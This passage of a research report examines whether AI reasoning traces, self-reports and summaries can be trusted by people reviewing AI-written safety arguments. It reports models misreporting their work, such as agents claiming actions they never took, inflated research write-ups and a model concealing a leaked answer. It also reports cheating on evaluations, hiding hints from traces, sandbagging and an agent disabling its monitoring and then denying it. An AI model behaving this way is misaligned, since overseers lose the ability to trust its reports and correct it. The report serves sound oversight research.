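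Repeating the training or doubling its length left the share of invalid traces at 29 to 32 per cent. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures to leading systems.

Larger models have also given right answers with bad arguments, at rates that depend heavily on the task and on what counts as a fault. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders found a valid proof behind only 59.5 per cent of the right answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to a set of mathematics problems. Two other models with similar scores on final answers did significantly better on proofs. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level mathematics, GPT-5.4 got 75 per cent on final answers and produced a complete solution in 49 per cent of cases. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) put the share of right answers with flawed reasoning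 at 50 to 69 per cent for three older models of seven or eight billion parameters, using a chosen cut-off on a quality score to define flawed reasoning.

In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, about half of the reasoning traces with at least one step that strayed from the text still reached the right answer. In some, the model used a fact it remembered from training, which happened to be true. In others, it corrected an earlier mistake, but the bad steps stayed in the trace.

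### Agents judged by their results

Tests of AI agents usually score the final state the agent produces, such as a changed customer booking or edited code. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on a customer-service benchmark and found that 27 to 78 per cent involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or misreporting data to the customer. GPT-5 made most of these judgements, including some about its own runs, so the range is rough. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed scoring procedure to coding agents' runs that had passed the tests, and classed 10.7 per cent as lucky because the agent had, for example, retried blindly or skipped verification. A messy search can still produce correct code, so this figure measures poor process more than wrong results.

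A bad process matters even when the result is good because the next case may be different. An agent that refunds an eligible customer without checking eligibility has done no harm yet, but it may refund an ineligible customer next. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether a model reviewer would notice such faults at an artificial support desk. Mohammadi wrote a script that handles every request correctly, then made faulty copies of its runs with one change each. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

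A 14-billion-parameter model that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these four faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. The rates therefore reflected only its general tendency to flag replies. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

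The step-checking model's success did not extend to the agent's final reply. In the fifth type of fault, the agent ended a correct run with an invented promise, such as that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The step-checking model caught one wording every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. These results come from one artificial environment and mainly one modest model, and Mohammadi chose the mix of faults. The method is useful more widely, because a claim that a model reviewer catches three-quarters of faulty safety arguments means little without knowing how often it flags sound arguments that match them in every other respect.

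An agent's report of the result can also be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent ended by claiming an action that the database showed it had not taken. Five model reviewers read such runs under various instructions, some with the full task specification. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at ranking false successes as more suspicious than real ones, because they tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

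In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, only 3 per cent of failures involved a false claim of success. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the independent check may not explain the whole gap.

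## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A reviewer does not need to know how the model reached its answer if people can check every premise of the argument from outside. The argument then depends on those checks, even if the model got there by luck or copying. But some premises depend on the model's own report, such as "I ran the test and it passed", and a reviewer who accepts one of these is relying on the text being faithful.

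*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, shows how a model can support its answer with evidence that people can check. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a short program, ran it and answered yes, but a sceptic would still have had to trust the model or its code. When the user pressed for evidence, the model produced a Pratt certificate. This lists the prime factors of the number minus one (2, 3, 5 and three 251s), along with another number that can pass certain arithmetic tests only if 474,397,531 is prime. The user can run those tests without trusting the model.

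The deployment argument contains both kinds of premise. Testing software can record the scores behind Step 1, so reviewers don't have to rely on the model's account of them. Step 2 holds only if the tested model was doing its best, which no one can certify. The trace the model wrote during the exercises is the obvious evidence of its effort, but a clean trace is weak evidence unless a model that was holding back would have revealed it there.

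### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers can test whether a trace is faithful only when they already know what drove the answer. Anthropic created such cases in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. After confirming that a model was using a hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned it.

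Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99 per cent of cases, and in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. A reviewer reading such a trace could not tell that the model had chosen the answer because of the hint.

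Other models acknowledge hints at widely varying rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only about 28.6 per cent of visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions, hints and models, found that trace and answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. A reviewer who sees only the answer can therefore miss much of the evidence about what influenced it.

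The method of measurement affects these percentages. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play simulated poker and compared the decision each one stated with the action it took. When a program extracted Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions from free text, it reported a mismatch in 26 per cent of those it could read. The figure fell to 0.7 per cent when the model had to put its decision on a labelled line. In the free text, the program had often picked up an option that the model had only considered.

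Wang did find a gap at an earlier point, between the reasoning and the decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, Haiku stated reasonable inputs and the right rule, then gave a decision that broke the rule. Nearly all of these decisions (99.5 per cent) were more cautious than the rule required, so something other than the stated rule was influencing them. A reader can catch this kind of unfaithfulness without access to the model by applying the rule to the stated inputs.

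### Clues that the model has to work out

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without mentioning it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reproduced Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tested what happens when the model has to work out the hint.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems, because a model can guess among four options. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any hint, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. In a hint experiment, some of those corrections could have been mistaken for unmentioned use of the hint. METR kept only problems the model had failed ten times out of ten, so that a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser,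 with a remark that adding four to its solution gave the target answer. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve them without it.

METR examined 21,272 runs across three models, using clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three runs in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This test is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the trace to mention the clue. By Anthropic's standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. In an example METR invented, a trace that attributes its numbers to a dream but sets out the whole calculation fails Anthropic's test but passes METR's.

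METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, trace and answer, but not the clue. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It caught about 99 per cent even when the clue was so easy that models often did not mention it. Expert red-teamers spent 119 hours writing prompts to hide the use of clues, including one that made the model reason like a caveman who gets numbers from the stars. They could not evade the detector, because the resulting traces looked unlike ordinary problem-solving.

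These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts and problems, which could have made them easier to tell apart. At a specificity of 96.2 per cent, the detector wrongly flags 38 of every 1,000 traces without the behaviour, so if one trace in a thousand contained it, a reviewer would get about 38 false alarms for each real case.

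### Why Anthropic and METR read the evidence differently

Anthropic and METR hardly disagree about the data. Anthropic asked whether a reviewer can rule out bad behaviour because the trace does not mention it, and its experiments show that a model can act on a simple influence without mentioning it. METR asked whether traces contain enough information to detect behaviour that matters. It treats a trace as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do without writing it down, so it expects traces to be informative when the work is hard. Anthropic acknowledged in its limitations that its questions did not require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning.

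It is still unclear which dangerous behaviours need written reasoning. METR expects that planning sabotage or inserting a hidden flaw into code usually would. It thinks simpler behaviours may leave no sign in the reasoning, such as weighing an applicant's race or sex when reading a CV or acting slightly differently during a test. Sandbagging may or may not need written reasoning. A model can fail one exercise just by submitting the wrong string, but failing hundreds at a believable rate, and keeping up the pretence under questioning, would probably require planning.

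The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, which are capture-the-flag exercises like those in the deployment argument. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. These acts are more elaborate than choosing option A, yet the models often wrote nothing about cheating in their traces. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

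This is a reason not to rely on traces alone, even for fairly complex behaviour. But AISI's monitor, a language model, also read the log of actions, and an attack on the wrong machine appears there whether or not the monitored model wrote about it. Sandbagging is harder to detect from the log because it may consist of not doing something. That makes other evidence more important for Step 2, such as whether further training on the exercises reveals an ability that the first attempts did not show.

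Training can also make traces less revealing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues for less confidence in Claude Mythos Preview's traces because Anthropic accidentally exposed them to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes.

### Steps written after the answer was settled

A trace can mention every influence and still mislead about how the model used its reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in a trace the model settles on its answer. They studied nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they converted the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3, then checked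 whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

The internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches the researchers detected, 58 per cent were steps in which the signal had already stabilised but the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. To test whether these steps affected the answer, the researchers cut traces short and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at one of these steps than at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more.

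The pattern was hard to recognise. Three model judges who saw only the text put 82 per cent of the inspected cases in a different category. But the measure is indirect. It tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it shows little about how models reach wrong ones. The results also varied greatly between types of problem, and the largest models had 32 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems.

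Suppose the author model's trace considers at length whether the exercises resemble real attacks, then decides that they do. Given this finding, the length and balance of that discussion are poor evidence that the model was undecided when it began. A reviewer can still assess the points it raises as arguments, and they may be good ones.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed where the model ended up. Let *V*(*s*) be the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text so far, *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the same chance after it has also written step *a*. The importance of the step, which the researchers call its advantage, is

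*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

They estimated these chances by having the model continue 50 times from each point, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error and raised the chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

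Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of the steps written by the smallest model. Du and colleagues asked other models to identify these steps from the text alone. They scored how well each judge ranked consequential steps above the others, and compared this with the best score possible given the noise in their estimates. The best untrained judge reached a ninth of that score. Judges trained for the task reached about half of it on responses with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on responses with right answers. The traces came from small models solving maths problems. The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

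Du and colleagues asked a small model for moral judgements on 100 real-life stories. Without a cue, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue suggesting the answer, like those in the hint experiments, only 15 per cent did. Even a trace that mentions a hint may therefore contain reasoning that made no difference.

Advantage measures how much a step influenced the model, which is different from how much the argument depends on that step. A calculation can be essential to a proof and still have an advantage of zero, because the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. A reviewer checking whether an argument is sound can look for the steps it depends on by asking what would follow if each one were false. The results of Du and colleagues matter more to someone searching the tested model's traces for the moment when it decided to hold back, because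 they suggest that the decisive step may look like all the others.

### What models report about their own work

When the model writing a safety argument also did some of the work behind it, the argument relies on the model's account of that work. The customer-service agents in Advani's study often claimed to have completed actions that the database showed they had not taken. Models also misreport research, where there may be no database to check their claims against.

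*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could tell because it had measured the gains. A reader with only the write-ups would have wrongly concluded that AI can already automate AI R&D.

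Anthropic describes a subtler case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety testing of the model. An earlier version of the model was asked a numerical question and told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity suggests that this was an accident. The model then submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, writing in its trace that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

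A reviewer who saw only the submission would have seen an accurate estimate, made more convincing by a sensible margin of error. The trace revealed the concealment, which fits Young's finding that traces reveal more than answers do. A log of database searches would have shown the leak even if the trace had not mentioned it. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version of the model, and it found only a few cases of earlier versions covering up wrongdoing.

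Asking the model is not a reliable remedy. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be because they misunderstood the rules. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. These cases cannot show how common false reports are, because researchers usually discover one only when they can compare it with another record.

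Misreporting can also leave an evaluator without a usable result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results under three ways of treating the cheating:

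| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when a developer wants to claim a high ability. An inability argument, such as the deployment argument, must instead avoid underestimating the model's ability. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure could make the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

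## What is lost when reasoning is shortened?

METR's detector caught models using clues because it had access to their full traces, and Young found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their traces than in their visible answers. Reviewers often have less to read, because developers train models to reason in fewer words and some companies show outsiders a summary instead of the trace. Summarising doesn't change the model, but training it to write less can also change how it behaves.

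### Training a model to write less

A model writes its trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *How LLM Reasoning Works*, a programmer's blog post, a trace of 10,000 tokens means 10,000 steps before the answer begins. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to shorten traces.

One common approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of adding pressure on length:

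- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if the answer is right. An attempt that already fits earns nothing extra for being shorter.
- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus α × |target − actual length|, where α sets the strength of the penalty.
- **A group length penalty** compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt of *n* tokens gets a length score of 0.5 − (*n* − *n*min) / (*n*max − *n*min), so right answers of 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer never gains from being short.

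None of the three rewards a trace for including what drove the answer. A sentence in which the model admits to following the user's opinion uses tokens and adds no reward, so it is an obvious candidate for removal.

Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning by asking it to be concise, deleting tokens from the reasoning, removing some of the model's weights (pruning) or blending its weights with those of another model (merging). Another method is to train the model on pairs of responses in which the better response is the shorter one.

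A short trace may contain less reasoning, rather than a condensed version of a longer line of thought. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have adjustable effort settings. They compared finished low- and medium-effort traces with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. But at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower effort finishing sooner, and the differences between pairs of unfinished traces were smaller and mixed. High effort could still reach better answers if allowed to finish. In these tests, the shorter trace mostly contained less work, which can mean more mistakes. Another model, Qwen3-14B, answered 50.4 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent after at most 512 tokens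 and 76.6 per cent after at most 8,192.

### Changes in the model's behaviour

Researchers usually judge a shortening method by the accuracy it preserves and the tokens it saves. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, also looked at safety, factual reliability and robustness across languages. They compared each shortened model with its own original on up to four tests: 400 harmful requests, 176 harmful tasks for agents, questions that the supplied text could not answer, and exam questions in 29 languages. They tried the widest range of methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

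| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is better) | Admitted the text held no answer | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Prompt: "Be concise." | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Token deletion | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Trained on preferred shorter responses | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

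L1 made the model less safe on both safety tests but improved its knowledge and accuracy scores, so a developer who checked only those two scores would have thought the model was better. With 400 requests, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance, but a gap of ten is unlikely to be. An automatic classifier judged the responses and agreed with people on 90 per cent of a sample of 513.

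The damage differed between models. On one with 1.5 billion parameters, L1 hardly affected safety, but the model recognised 34.6 per cent of unanswerable questions, down from 51.0 per cent.

Length alone does not explain these results. L1 shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on the harmful requests from an average of 682 tokens to 553. Instructing the model to be concise lengthened it to 880, and the safety score still fell. For another eight-billion-parameter model, one form of merging cut the average from 1,378 tokens to 224, while safe responses rose from 71.5 to 75.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that retraining may overwrite the weights that make a model refuse, or that a longer trace may give the model room to consider whether a request is harmful.

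Their own method, which trains on preferred shorter responses, can shorten reasoning with little loss. It cut traces by 19.3 per cent on standard reasoning tests and stayed within one point of the original on three of the four measures. On two sets of harder competition problems, though, the traces became 4.5 and 6.7 per cent longer.

Zeng and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after shortening a model's reasoning, even when accuracy has not dropped. This recommendation would also apply to the tests that support the deployment argument.

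### What shorter traces still reveal

While Zeng and colleagues measured how models with shortened reasoning behave, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether such models' traces are still useful to a reader. They trained three open models of four to eight billion parameters on competition maths, then examined the models' traces on other tasks.

Their measure of faithfulness is whether a trace helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. A predictor, itself a language model, sees a question and the answer that the tested model gave. It must then predict the answer to a related question, such as one about the same patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The predictor does this with and without the trace. If its accuracy is *a*₀ without the trace and *a*₁ with it, the score is

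(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

The original Qwen3-8B's traces raised accuracy from 68.3 to 77.8 per cent, which closes about 30 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting. For Olmo3-7B, L1 made the traces about 70 per cent shorter and cut the score from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But the group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65 per cent shorter and raised the score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent, so a much shorter trace can still be just as useful.

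The main cause of the losses was that the trained models became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for only 1 per cent of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its traces still described glucose as the main risk factor, but the score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. A reviewer could find such a trace reasonable and still wrongly predict the model's answer for the next patient. Running the same question several times would expose this inconsistency, which a closer reading of one trace would miss.

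### Influences that drop out of sight

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning whether a model reviewer that reads only the trace can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. The test comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and, like Anthropic's hint experiments, relies on a cue in the prompt. The scoring allows for cued answers that the model would have given anyway. If a model gives the cued answer in 50 per cent of runs with the cue and 20 per cent without, the cue accounts for at least 60 per cent of the cued answers, and a reviewer that flags 60 per cent of them gets the maximum score for detection. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises false alarms. A reviewer that always flags, or never does, scores 0.

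Flattery remained easy to see in the shortened reasoning. In these tests the prompt revealed the user's views, and the model tended to shift its advice to match them. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it. The training did not make the models more prone to flattery.

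Clinical cues were harder to detect after heavy shortening. These cues were sentences the researchers added to medical exam questions, saying that most of the reader's colleagues believed a certain wrong answer or that doctors most often gave it as the diagnosis. Under the tightest L1 setting, with a budget of 512 tokens, the detection score dropped by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Under most other settings, it dropped by 0.1 or less.

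When Qwen3-8B gave the cued answer after being trained to shorten its reasoning, it tended not to mention the cue. The reviewer judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40 per cent of these responses, against 6 per cent before training. In one case, a teenager developed muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, and the cue named the wrong drug. The original model gave the cue as its reason for choosing that drug, while the trained model gave clinical reasons for the same choice.

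With Qwen3-4B, the trace often still mentioned the cue but no longer gave it as the reason for the answer. Instead, the trace presented a clinical argument and then cited the cue as agreeing with it, for example by saying that colleagues "correctly identify" the answer. The share of such responses rose from 11 to 37 per cent. A search for mentions of the cue would count these traces as disclosing it, but a reader would think the colleagues' view only confirmed the answer and would look for the cause elsewhere. An author model could do the same in the deployment argument by mentioning that the developer expects the model to be safe, then presenting its own analysis as an independent reason to agree.

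A reviewer cannot tell from the length of a trace whether this has happened. Under the tightest L1 setting, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The drop depended on how short the traces were relative to the model's original ones. A reviewer can ask the developer for that ratio.

These models were small and trained only on maths, and none of the tests involved agents doing long tasks. Other evidence is mixed. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, but found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model despite its shorter traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention two earlier studies of length penalties. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to cheat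 while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks.

### What companies show in place of the trace

OpenAI does not return the raw traces of its reasoning models. Programmers can request a summary, set to "auto", "concise" or "detailed", according to *How LLM Reasoning Works*, which draws on the companies' documentation. The post reports that Google also returns only summaries through its API, though it charges for the full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, reports that the raw text is available in Google's cloud console.

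Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's interface returns a model's raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* lists a setting that returns the raw trace, and *When the Chain Breaks* reported the same for Claude Opus 4 in March. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that several Claude models displayed summaries about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. The accounts may cover different models or settings, so a reviewer who receives "the reasoning" from a developer needs to ask whether it is the raw trace or a summary.

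The same paper compared summaries with hidden reasoning for 18 competition maths answers by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The summaries often gave the order of events accurately. In nine of the Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, and eight of the corresponding summaries showed this. But one summary covered only how to format the answer and left out all the mathematics. Another stated a value as definite when the model had recalled it tentatively, and others presented a check of an answer as its derivation.

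Sometimes the summary of a model's reasoning is missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt, the summary was empty in 50, 20 or 7 per cent of cases, although the models had used 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning on average. The researchers did not score the summaries because the summaries could be unfaithful as well as incomplete.

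Li and colleagues recommend that every claim about overseeing a model's reasoning state what the observer could see, because evidence from one level of access may not apply at another. For example, METR's 99.3 per cent detection rate is for a detector that read traces, so it should not be quoted for a reviewer who reads summaries.

How much a summary adds to the answer alone depends on the reader and the test, so a summary may appear informative in one set-up and nearly useless in another. According to Yeadon and colleagues, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much better readers could predict whether an answer was correct when they also had a summary or a trace. The benefit changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the original question. Yeadon and colleagues warn that a reader can do well on such tests just by recognising hard questions.

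People may trust an answer more because it comes with a summary. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten reasoning problems of the kind used in law school admission tests. Those who saw a summary beside the model's answer did no better than those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the answer more.

### Errors in summaries of evidence

The author model in the deployment argument also has to summarise test logs and other documents. Deep-research systems do similar work. Several AI agents search the web, condense what they find and pass it to an orchestrator agent, which assembles a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three leading open-source systems. It sampled up to ten sentences per type of agent on each of 20 tasks, and used a language model to compare each sentence with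 the material the agent had received.

Agents that condensed one document at a time did best. In MS-Agent, 0.9 per cent of the sampled sentences from single-document summaries contained a mistake, against 14.9 per cent in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a weaker model. Two systems also copied passages word for word, and 3.8 and 6.4 per cent of these passages counted as mistakes because they had lost necessary context.

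The third system, AI-Q, summarised all the documents that a search returned, and 62.0 per cent of the sentences in its summaries contained a mistake. Mistakes included unsupported claims, but also true claims with a missing or incomplete citation and claims based on material that itself had no citation, so the figure is not the share of sentences that were false. A missing citation is less serious for a reviewer than an invented claim, but it makes invented claims harder to find.

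Combining sources gives a model more chances to attribute a fact to the wrong source, so a gap in this direction is plausible. The size of the gap is less certain because the systems also used different models. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on 76 per cent of 50 sampled sentences.

Some mistakes remained in the finished reports. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported claims, and most of the rest concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 per cent of the errors were unsupported claims, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. A reviewer of a safety argument should be especially wary of this kind of error, because a precise figure with a reference looks like strong evidence.

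The method tests each sentence against the agent's own input, so a faithful summary of a false note passes. It also tests only what the agent wrote, so a summary could pass and still leave out the most important fact in the source.

### Three lost caveats

Suppose the author model has made the following notes, invented here, on Step 2 of the deployment argument, the claim that the tests would have found a dangerous ability:

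> The exercises probably cover the techniques that attackers use against power grids, although I found only two published attacks to compare them with. The testers trained the model further on 12 exercises it had failed, and it then solved 5. They had no time to repeat the full set. I assumed an amateur would use the model alone, without the free attack software that the testers blocked. On balance, the tests should have found a dangerous ability if the model had one.

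The reviewer receives this summary:

> The exercises cover the techniques that attackers use against power grids. The tests would have found a dangerous ability.

The summary leaves out the word "probably" and the reason for it, a failed check (further training showed that the first results understated the model's ability), and the assumption of no outside software.

Say that the tests detect the ability only if the exercises are realistic, the results reflect the model's full ability, and amateurs would work without other software. A reader of the summary has no particular reason to doubt any of these and might give each a chance of 0.95. Someone who reads the notes might reduce the chances to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. If the three are independent, their product is *d*, the chance that the tests would find the ability. The earlier formula, with a starting chance of 20 per cent that the model has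 the ability, then gives:

| What the reviewer reads | *d* | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.86 | 3.4% |
| Summary and the hedge | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| Summary and the assumption | 0.54 | 10.3% |
| Summary and the failed check | 0.36 | 13.8% |
| Full notes | 0.19 | 16.8% |

If the developer may deploy only when the chance is below 5 per cent, the summary supports deployment but the full notes do not. Restoring any one of the three caveats to the summary would reverse the decision. The numbers are guesses, but after reading the full notes, the reviewer is nearly as uncertain as before the tests.

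A check like that of Hirsch and colleagues would probably flag the first sentence of the summary, because the notes support that claim only with a "probably". It could not flag the omission of the failed check or the assumption, because no sentence in the summary mentions them. To find those omissions, someone has to list the caveats in the notes and look for each one in the summary. The list is usually short, even when the notes are long.

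### The case for shortening

A full trace does not help a reviewer who cannot get through it. Users in the study behind *When the Chain Breaks* found long traces repetitive and poorly structured, and some complained that there was no summary. Much of a trace may also be unnecessary for reaching the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in several open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. However, the argument may still need a step that had no effect on the answer, as with the steps that Du and colleagues tested.

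A model can answer a question about as accurately from a well-chosen extract as from its own reasoning trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The researchers replaced the model's trace with document sentences containing the needed facts, cut to the same length. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points on one set of questions and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on the other. The test was favourable because the researchers had a key marking the relevant sentences. A summariser of safety evidence has no such key, and must judge whether the log in which the model stopped just short of the hidden string is relevant.

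The trace's final line alone also came within 2.0 points of the whole trace. So a text can be enough to reproduce an answer but contain almost nothing that would help a reviewer check it.

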